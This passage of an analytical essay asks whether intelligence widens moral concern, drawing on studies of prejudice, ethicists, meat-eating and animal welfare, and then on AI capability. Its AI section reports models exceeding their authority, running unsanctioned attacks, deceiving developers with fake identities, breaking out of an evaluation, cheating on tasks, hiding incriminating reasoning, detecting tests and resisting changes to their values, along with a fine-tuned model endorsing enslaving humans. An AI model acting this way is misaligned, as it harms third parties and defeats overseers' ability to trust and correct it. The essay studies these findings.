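If intelligence had led people to reject prejudice independently, the link between intelligence and lower prejudice should have been at least as strong when prejudice was respectable, because there was more of it to reject. Wodtke's results fit better with intelligent people learning which opinions are acceptable, though he could not rule out that some of them had helped change which opinions were acceptable.

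The results also depend on which groups researchers ask about. In 2016 the psychologists Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford analysed a survey of 5,914 Americans' attitudes to 24 groups. People with lower verbal ability disliked groups such as ethnic minorities more, while people with higher verbal ability disliked groups such as Christian fundamentalists and big business more. Disliking big business is different from disliking people for their race, but the result makes it doubtful that intelligence reduces hostility in general.

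Crime is closer to the evidence that step 2 needs, because it is behaviour and not just opinion. Thomas Frisell and his colleagues (2012) compared the conscription tests of about 700,000 Swedish men with their criminal records. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction for violence, with a standardised effect of −0.19. Adjusting for childhood social class barely changed the effect. Between full brothers, who share much of their upbringing and half of their genes, it shrank to −0.10. So family background explains a substantial part of the link, but not all of it.

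This is the strongest result here in favour of step 2, but it is hard to apply to slavery. Violent crime usually harms the criminal as well as the victim, so people who think ahead have a selfish reason to avoid it, if only to stay out of prison. The same foresight gave planters a selfish reason to buy more slaves.

### From good reasoning to good conduct

Intelligent people seem to be little better than others at judging their own side fairly, which might otherwise have given them an advantage. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed research on "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes, and found that it had very little relation to intelligence.

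In one of their experiments, Americans read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Both groups had been given the Explorer's actual statistics. Participants with above-average intelligence for the group showed just as much bias as the rest. Most of the participants in this research were university students, so it covers a limited range of ability.

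Intelligence did help in experiments where researchers explicitly told people to set their own beliefs aside. This may explain why able people could ignore the case against slavery until someone pressed them to look at it from the other side. The Germantown settlers did this by asking their fellow Quakers to imagine being captured at sea. Cartwright's medical colleagues had no reason to tell him to set his beliefs aside.

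Professional moral philosophers should have an advantage over other people, because considering the other side is part of their job. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared them with other professors on 18 measures, including whether they voted, answered students' emails and paid their conference fees. Across 17 of these measures combined, ethicists behaved badly in 20.8% of about 8,500 observations, compared with 21.1% of about 9,600 for other philosophers.

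The difference between opinion and conduct was clearest for meat. About 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. On a secondary measure, ethicists were more likely than either group to say they never ate it.

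Many of the norms in these studies are minor, such as not leaving a cup behind in a conference room, and breaking them is far less serious than owning a person. Until 2019, all the research also came from Schwitzgebel, Rust and their collaborators. That year, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and likewise found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was again meat, which the ethicists condemned more and reported eating less.

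Schwitzgebel later found better evidence that argument can change conduct. He, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then examined their campus meal card purchases. The Daily Nous post *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat fell from 52% to 45% of spending in the meat group, with no sign of a rebound in the two months of data. A later Daily Nous post, *How Do Moral Philosophy Courses Affect Student Behavior?*, reports that 43% of that group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

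Because people were randomly assigned to what they studied, intelligence, class and earlier schooling probably don't explain the difference. A short course in moral argument made some people act better, at least if the argument was right. But the argument came from their teachers, and they could act on it by choosing something else from the same menu, whereas a planter who accepted the case against slavery had to give up most of what he owned.

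## Whether concern has reached beings that cannot press their claims

Enslaved people wrote books, ran away, went on strike and fought, and some of them found allies whom their owners had to obey. People facing a superintelligence might have no such leverage, so their treatment could depend almost entirely on whether it cared about them. Farm animals are already in roughly that position, because they can struggle and cry out but can't sign a petition or join an army.

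If growing capability makes agents care about the weak for their own sake, animals should have benefited as well as enslaved people. Animals should have benefited much less if enslaved people did so mainly because they could make slavery costly, or because voters saw them as fellow human beings.

The comparison is not exact. People could tell a superintelligence what they wanted, and it would understand them far better than farmers understand hens. But humans share a long evolutionary history with other animals, which helps us recognise their pain and fear, and a machine might have less in common with us than we have with those animals.

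### Animals killed for food

People slaughtered over 85.4 billion land animals in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which compiles United Nations data. That is about ten for every person alive. The number grew by 1.79% in a year, twice as fast as the human population. The yearly total, which excludes the male chicks that egg producers kill, has risen continuously for 60 years, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Faunalytics' 2026 update counts 4.2 billion ducks for 2024.

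The figures for fish are larger. They are also much less certain, because fishing fleets report tonnes and researchers have to estimate how many fish a tonne contains. Compassion in World Farming (2024), a campaign group whose research manager co-wrote the estimate, puts the wild catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year between 2000 and 2019. Fishcount estimates that fish farmers killed another 120 billion in 2019, nine times as many as in 1990.

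As people have grown richer, they have mostly bought more meat. The average person eats almost twice as much as in the mid-twentieth century, and Sentient Media attributes nearly all of the increase to chicken, consumption of which rose from 2.86 kilograms a person in 1961 to 16.96 in 2021. In China, meat consumption rose from under 5 kilograms a person in 1961 to around 60 today. It has fallen in some countries, including Germany, where it went from about 61 kilograms a person in 2018 to about 52 in 2023. But people can eat less meat and still kill more animals if they switch from beef to chicken, since it takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.

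Science has also made it possible to use animals more intensively, much as the cotton gin did with slaves. At eight weeks old, modern meat chickens weigh more than four times as much as a 1950s breed raised on the same feed, and many have trouble walking. By the estimates in Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*, 99% of livestock in the United States live on factory farms.

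### Welfare laws

Lawmakers and voters have nevertheless given some animals more protection. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. Californians voted in 2018 to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. Poland is one of the world's largest fur producers, but in December 2025 its president signed a law that will close the country's fur farms by the end of 2033.

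Other reforms have stalled or gone backwards. New Zealand's High Court ruled in 2020 that the government had acted unlawfully in letting farmers keep sows in crates too narrow to turn round in. The rules allowing the crates were due to expire in December 2025, but Parliament gave farmers another ten years. The European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose an end to all cages, but it missed that deadline. In July 2025 the US federal government sued California over its egg rules, arguing that they raised prices.

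Legal protection is also weakest for the most numerous animals. The US law on humane slaughter covers cattle, pigs and sheep but not chickens, which make up the vast majority of the land animals Americans kill. According to Compassion in World Farming's *The scale of fish farming exposed* (2023), less than 1% of farmed fish have any species-specific legal protection at slaughter.

Most of these laws regulate how people use animals but still let people own and kill them. Britain similarly regulated slavery in the 1820s, when it told its colonies to restrict flogging, and it freed the slaves about ten years later. But France had required owners to feed and clothe their slaves since 1685, and it did not abolish slavery for good until 1848. Rules about decent treatment may lead to abolition, or they may make people more comfortable with continuing the practice.

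### Children and adults

If better reasoning widens the moral circle, adults should generally have a wider one than young children. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Participants could save one boat or say they couldn't decide.

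When one boat held a person and the other held a dog, 85% of adults chose to save the person and 8% chose the dog. Of the children, 35% chose the person, 28% chose the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of children chose the dogs, while 61% of adults still chose the person. Children valued pigs less than dogs, but even with pigs they were much less likely than adults to put a person first.

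The children rated the intelligence of people, dogs and pigs, and their capacity to suffer, about as adults did, so they did not have an inflated idea of what animals are like. Some children may have just chosen the bigger number, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those who had saved ten plates instead of a person. A smaller second study asked what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do, and the results were similar.

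In a follow-up with American and Spanish participants, *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children simply cared less than adults about intelligence. The researchers told participants a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less clever. Even when the person and the monkey were equally clever, children were less inclined than adults to save the person. But when the Spanish participants had to choose between one person and five monkeys, children and adults did not differ significantly.

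These results count against the idea that concern automatically widens as a mind matures. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn the adult ranking from their society, perhaps in adolescence, when they find out more about how people use animals. If so, people adopted a narrower view even as they became better at reasoning.

The studies don't show that children treat animals better than adults do, because saving an imaginary dog requires no sacrifice. Most of the children in the first studies also came from cities, where they would have known animals mainly as pets and cartoon characters. Someone who thinks human lives are worth far more than dogs' lives will say the adults got the right answer because they reason better.

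### A class on eating meat

The experiments on meat ethics at the University of California, Riverside, are better evidence for step 2. Farm animals could not pressure the students, so if the students changed what they ate, something about the class had probably persuaded them.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students, some of whom discussed eating meat while others discussed charity. Each group had one short reading, one 50-minute discussion and an optional video. The charity reading was Singer's case for giving money to the poor instead of spending it on luxuries. Assignment was only partly random because the researchers could not fully control which groups students joined.

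The fall from 52% to 45% applies only to purchases of at least $4.99. Across all 13,642 receipts, from 495 students, the share containing meat fell from 28% to 25% in the meat group and hardly changed in the charity group. A second test, which gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, found no effect. Only a third of the students used the vouchers, and in each group 10% of those who did chose a meal without meat. The charity students were also less likely than the meat students to say they planned to avoid luxuries, so Singer's article may have discouraged some of them.

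Singer and Cokelet had predicted that students would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change, because of his earlier findings about ethics professors. Even after seeing the results, he told Scientific American that social influence had probably mattered most and rational argument least. All the instructors who taught the meat material were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

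In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment with 730 students. This time most instructors were not vegetarians, and only half the students saw a film about factory farms. According to Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Yep, It Replicates! Students Eat Less Meat After Studying the Ethics*, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, but only from 31% to 30% among students who had not taken the courses. It fell from 30% to 25% among those who saw no film, and from 28% to 23% among those with non-vegetarian instructors. The effect therefore did not depend on the film or on having a vegetarian instructor, though classmates could still have influenced each other.

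So a reading and a discussion can lead people to do slightly less harm to beings that cannot reward or punish them. In the first study, the change lasted an estimated several weeks to a few months. The students changed because someone presented the animals' case, which the animals could not do themselves, and not because the students had become more intelligent.

### A circle that moved

Singer took the metaphor of an expanding circle from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described concern spreading from the family to the nation, then to humanity and finally to animals. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that this history covers only the beings that people have started to care about. He thinks modern societies have also excluded many of the beings their ancestors cared about most, such as gods, dead relatives and sacred animals, and asks whether "shifting"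 might be a better word than "expanding".

Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state and feared the anger of a neglected god. Most governments now give no weight to what a god might want. But people who stop believing in a god disregard its interests because they think it doesn't exist, not because they think its interests don't matter. Gwern anticipates this reply by quoting C. S. Lewis, who said that we do not become more humane by ceasing to execute witches if we have only stopped believing in them. By the same reasoning, it isn't moral decline to stop considering gods because we no longer believe in them.

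The point still matters for a forecast because learning more can remove beings from the circle of moral concern as well as add them. A superintelligence might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that human minds lack whatever makes a being matter. It could then disregard us without any change in its values.

The dead are a harder case, since nobody doubts that they existed. In 1379 William of Wykeham, a rich bishop, founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains and required the college to keep them and the choir even if it ran short of money. Gwern quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reported that it now had one chaplain and said two prayers a year for its founder. Wykeham had written the rules and provided the money, but he couldn't enforce the rules once he was dead. People who trusted an AI to look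 after them might eventually be in a similar position, except that they could still be harmed, while Wykeham's successors could argue that he could not.

Sacred animals are weaker evidence for Gwern's view, because being sacred did not always protect them. Egyptians associated the ibis with the god Thoth and killed and mummified millions of ibises as offerings to him. Hindu reverence has protected cows in India much better.

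The treatment of infants is probably the best evidence against Gwern. Early Roman law, which he cites, required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn at once. Infanticide is now a crime almost everywhere, although infants are as powerless as any animal. Gwern sees no consistent trend, because attitudes to abortion have gone back and forth and some people count abortion as killing a child. Even if he is wrong about that, people have reasons to care about infants that a machine would not have to care about us, since every adult was once an infant and many have children.

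### Judging the past by the present

McCluskey's worry, that people who judge the past by their own standards would see progress even in a mere change of fashion, can be put in numbers. Suppose a society has yes-or-no views on 100 moral questions, and in each century every view has a 10% chance of flipping. The average share of today's views that the society already held *k* centuries ago is:

(1 + 0.8^k) ÷ 2

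This gives 55% agreement with today's answers ten centuries ago, 66% five centuries ago, 82% two centuries ago and 90% one century ago. Someone who treats today's answers as correct will see a thousand years of steady improvement, although the views only drifted. Someone from ten centuries ago would see the same changes as a steady decline.

Huemer's list of liberal reforms is open to this objection because he judges history by his own society's values. He answers that the changes are too orderly to be chance, but this depends on which changes belong on the list, and including Gwern's examples would make the changes look much less orderly.

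We can judge moral change by a standard that doesn't depend on what we now believe, such as what the affected beings wanted at the time. Enslaved people ran away under every system of slavery, so abolition was an improvement by their standards as well as ours. We can't ask hens what they want, but researchers have found that a hen about to lay will push through a heavy door to reach a nest, and the old battery cages had no nests. By this standard, farmers treated hens worse for much of the twentieth century, while their customers were growing richer and better educated.

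### Whether it is still too early to tell

People who expect moral convergence can reply that abolition once looked hopeless too. The Atlantic slave trade was at its height when the British campaign began, so the record number of animals being slaughtered doesn't mean a campaign for them will fail. In an essay for Our World in Data, Max Roser imagines grandchildren who find it hard to believe that we killed more than 200 million chickens every day. The abolitionists William Wilberforce and Thomas Buxton also helped to found Britain's first lasting animal welfare society in 1824.

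However, the argument for animals is not new. In 1789, only two years after the London committee against the slave trade formed, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham compared the treatment of animals to slavery and wrote that what mattered was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. Britain passed its act to free the slaves 44 years later. People are now killing more animals than ever, 237 years after Bentham published his comparison. One likely reason is that animals can't organise a revolt or publish an account of their lives, as Olaudah Equiano did in his *Interesting Narrative*. Another is that most voters eat meat, whereas few British voters owned slaves. Both reasons suggest that a good argument is not enough by itself.

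The claim that concern for animals will arrive *eventually* fits any record so far. To make it testable, its supporters would have to name a measure and a date. They might predict that by 2075 the richest and best educated countries will kill far fewer animals per person than they do now, counting imports, even if meat substitutes still cost more than meat.

The early signs for animals are mostly poor. In 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming, although it allowed 25 years for the change. In Gallup polls, 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% in 2023. Germany's falling meat consumption is more encouraging, if it lasts and people don't replace beef with chicken.

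Suppose instead that slaughter declines only after companies learn to grow meat from cells more cheaply than farmers can raise animals. (Italy, Florida and Texas have banned the sale of such meat, partly to protect farmers.) Animals would benefit just as much, but the decline would mainly show that people stop harming the powerless when they lose nothing by stopping. That would offer little reassurance to people using land and energy that a superintelligence wanted, because it would have to give up those resources to spare them.

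## Whether AI systems behave better as they become more capable

Step 3 of the argument is that whatever widened human moral concern will also widen the concern of any agent that reasons. AI systems now reason well enough to provide some evidence about this. None of them is a superintelligence, and the leading ones all learned from human writing, so they are poor stand-ins for an alien mind. But they are the only non-human reasoners that people can put questions to.

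Comparing more and less capable AI systems can't easily show whether capability improves behaviour, because developers also train the systems to behave well. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further, rewarding helpful and honest answers and penalising harmful ones. Developers have worked on this training over the same years in which they made their models more capable. A model from 2026 could therefore behave better than one from 2023 even if its extra capability contributed nothing. Schooling raises a similar problem when studying people, though schools have less control over their pupils than developers have over their models.

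### What a fair test would need

A fair test would vary capability while holding moral training fixed. A developer could train models of several sizes on the same text, then give them all the same further training, which may or may not include lessons about right and wrong. Researchers would put each model in situations where it could reach its goal faster by harming someone weaker, and count how often it did so. If step 3 is right, the more capable models should do so less often.

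Even then, the results would be easy to misread. A larger model learns more of the moral opinions in the same text, so it might behave better without having reasoned its way to anything. It is also more likely to detect that researchers are testing it.

A more capable model also succeeds more often at whatever it attempts. Suppose two models each attempt something harmful in 40% of runs. If the weaker one succeeds in an eighth of its attempts and the stronger one in three-quarters, the weaker model will do harm in 5% of runs and the stronger in 30%, even though both attempt it equally often. Researchers therefore need to count attempts as well as completed harms.

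No published study of leading models seems to meet all these conditions, but several come close enough to be useful.

### What larger models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the options swapped. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

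More capable models had more coherent preferences. An incoherent model might prefer a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' answers did so in less than 1%.

The researchers then tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

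P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It gives 50% when the two averages are equal and 84% when the fraction in the brackets is 1. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the outcome that the formula ranked highest.

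An agent can have coherent goals and still be unkind, as Fitzhugh's defence of slavery shows. Petersen expected an agent that made its goals coherent to start considering everyone else's goals, and these results give him only mixed support. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It also valued lives differently by country, and would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this ratio by assuming that the value of N lives rises with the logarithm of N. Because a logarithm flattens quickly, a moderate difference in preference becomes a large ratio of lives, so the ranking of countries is more trustworthy than the exact figure. The researchers note that the model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

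One of their results does favour step 3. More capable models tended to have a stronger dislike of outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, the kind of power slavery depends on. But a few of the capable models did not share this dislike, and the rest may have learned it from their developers or from the text they were trained on. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. This is a difficulty for Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AIs to revise their values when they hear a good argument, though an AI with good values would also have reason to resist having them replaced.

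The more capable models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. If so, the 23 models, like the countries that copied Britain's abolition, are much weaker evidence of moral convergence than 23 independent trials would be.

### Changing values without changing abilities

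Another way to test step 3 is to hold capability roughly fixed and see whether values can still change. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by further training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples mentioned ethics, politics or AI.

The researchers then tested the model on other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were seriously misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Its answers included praise for leading Nazis and the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

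In a control experiment, the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not start praising Nazis or recommending slavery, so the code did not cause the change by itself. It seems to have mattered that, in the original examples, the reply harmed someone who had trusted it.

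The 6,000 short examples probably changed little of GPT-4o's knowledge. The altered model could presumably still summarise the case against slavery, which was in its training data, yet it sometimes recommended enslaving people. This is good evidence for the weak orthogonality thesis, at least at GPT-4o's level of ability. It also counts against the hope that a mind that has learned every argument for abolition will oppose slavery.

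Values can also move in the other direction. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training had not covered.

Aaronson could accept all of this, since he allows that some effort can separate intelligence from good goals, and Betley and colleagues did make an effort. But their effort was small, and they weren't trying to make a model that favoured slavery. The effect was also weaker in GPT-3.5, an older and less capable model, possibly because more capable models draw more general lessons from their training, whether good or bad. If so, whether higher capability helps or hurts a developer would depend on how carefully and how well they train the model.

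### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It is considerably more capable than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and tests of the two have produced conflicting results about which behaves better.

Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) describes a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when its task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without additional safeguards, and Astra never did.

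These are large improvements, but OpenAI changed the moral training along with the capability. It credits changes ranging from the text it chose for Astra's initial training to the way it later graded Astra's behaviour. OpenAI also based the test of authority on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It therefore knew about this kind of failure before it released Astra and had good reason to train against it.

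Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that a model may be unreliable in other settings even if testers observed no failures. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much harsher and rejects any attempt to draw general conclusions about alignment from scores on everyday tasks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite result. It tested the models in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against harmful cyber activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI clarified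 the limits in the instructions.

Part of this increase could come from skill, since Astra may finish more of the attacks it begins. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions, including deceiving software developers with fake identities, more often than the older models did.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when its written reasoning described the reply as probably automated. Asking permission gave Astra an excuse in these cases, so it may not be a sign of better morals. Anderson's point that a more intelligent slave owner can find better excuses may also apply to machines.

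AISI thinks the main weakness of its test is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A model that thinks nobody real will be hurt might attack more freely, as people do in video games. But models have also broken rules when the consequences were real. During a routine evaluation, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run. Each model was tested in about a third of the runs.

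AISI has also counted how often models cheat, which it defines as breaking the limits of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut. It reports that every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on 475 runs of each model. With that many runs, differences this small could easily be chance, so the figures show no clear trend across these three successive OpenAI models.

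OpenAI's next two versions of Astra show no steady improvement in behavior either. In late September 2026, the company said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and by 9 percentage points on one of scientific work. But according to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

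The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 also shows why comparing released models can mislead. If developers withhold capable models that behave badly, the capable models they release will behave better than capable models in general. Someone who looked only at released models might then mistake the effect of the developers' choices for an effect of capability.

Better test scores also become weaker evidence as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look more moral as it got better at detecting tests.

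These results don't support the idea that capability alone makes AI systems behave better. They also don't show that capability makes the systems behave worse, because OpenAI changed several things at once with each new model.

### Models that have read only old texts

All these models have almost certainly learned from Equiano, Douglass and much later writing that condemns slavery. If they oppose it, we can't tell whether they reasoned their way to that view or learned it from those texts. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model only on texts from before a given year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls such systems "vintage" language models.

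A test of step 3 could work like this:

1. Collect texts written before 1700, and remove any later introductions and notes.
2. Train models of several sizes on these texts.
3. Improve their reasoning with mathematics and puzzles that have no moral content.
4. Ask each model whether slavery is wrong, and have it weigh arguments on both sides.

If greater capability leads reasoners to oppose slavery, the larger models' answers should condemn it more often than their training texts do. If larger models are only better imitators, their answers should match the mix of opinions in those texts more closely than smaller models' answers do.

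Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who expects an AI to imitate the beliefs it was trained on. He imagines giving a very smart AI everything the ancient Greeks knew and asking it how to land on the moon. He thinks it would reply that this is impossible because the moon is a god. But the Greeks did not all agree. The philosopher Anaxagoras taught that the moon was made of earth, and Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery was contrary to nature. A model trained on Greek texts would have learned both minority views. Comparing such models at different levels of capability would show whether the more capable ones side with minorities more often when the minorities are right.

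Asking the models about science as well would be a useful check. Levine and colleagues want to know whether vintage models can make discoveries that came after their texts end, and they mention a suggestion to test whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity. If a model could make later scientific discoveries but still defended slavery, this would count against Huemer's comparison between ethics and astronomy. If it could neither make those discoveries nor reject slavery, it might just be too weak for the test to be informative.

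Nobody seems to have published such a test for slavery. The nearest result comes from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained models on Polish texts from before 1918 and had two of them continue a phrase from the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model, with 107 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a common stereotype at the time. The larger one, with 349 million, wrote what looked like a demographic study but made up the figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

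The larger model had learned to express hostility in more respectable language, much as Cartwright used medical language to defend slavery. But the comparison used only one sample from each model, the prompt practically invited prejudice, and both models are tiny by current standards. It illustrates imitation at two model sizes but provides very little evidence about reasoning.

Larger vintage models exist, but they learned from texts too recent for a test about slavery. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English texts from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with about 7 billion parameters trained on texts published between 1700 and 1913. Many of those texts condemn slavery. Researchers could instead ask these models about issues on which opinion changed later, such as colonial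 rule or racial segregation.

A model with an earlier cutoff would have much less text to learn from. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the nineteenth century. A large collection of early English books, mostly printed before 1700, contains about 7 billion characters, or less than 2 billion tokens at roughly four characters per token. Vintage models reason poorly even with far more text than that. On a set of easy school science questions where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43%, talkie 56% and a smaller modern model 77%. Levine and colleagues plan much larger versions, which would at least allow a comparison between sizes.

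Modern ideas also get into these models. Talkie can give some details about the United Nations, founded in 1945, because its filters missed a few later texts. Its developers used a modern AI, Claude, to judge its answers during training, and they say this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. Such a judge might reward a model for condemning slavery without anyone intending it to. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by taking TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents and rejecting any that used words not found in the source, apart from a short list of common ones. Modern AI systems still wrote some of the questions and helped choose the examples.

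*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to model moral change. The researchers used texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to produce a smaller and a larger model for each century, 18 in all. They scored each model's values on 19 scales, using 5,104 questions. In one task, an AI sees how values change from century to century and must anticipate the next change. It scores higher the closer its values are to those of later centuries.

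Comparing the two model sizes for each century may not test step 3 reliably, because Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, a modern model already trained on recent text. If the larger seventeenth-century model opposed slavery more than the smaller one, the reason might only be that it retained more from twenty-first-century text. The scoring also counts later values as better. McCluskey's worry about fashion applies here, because an AI that predicted fashions well would score well even if there had been no moral progress.

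Vintage models could also provide fairly independent trials of whether capable agents come to oppose slavery. History offers very few, because most countries copied abolition from others. Researchers could train separate models on English, Chinese and Arabic texts from before the British campaign. If capable models from all three groups came to oppose slavery, that would be good evidence that abolition did not depend on Britain's quarrel with its colonies. It would be weaker evidence about other minds, because all the models would have learned from writers with human sympathies.
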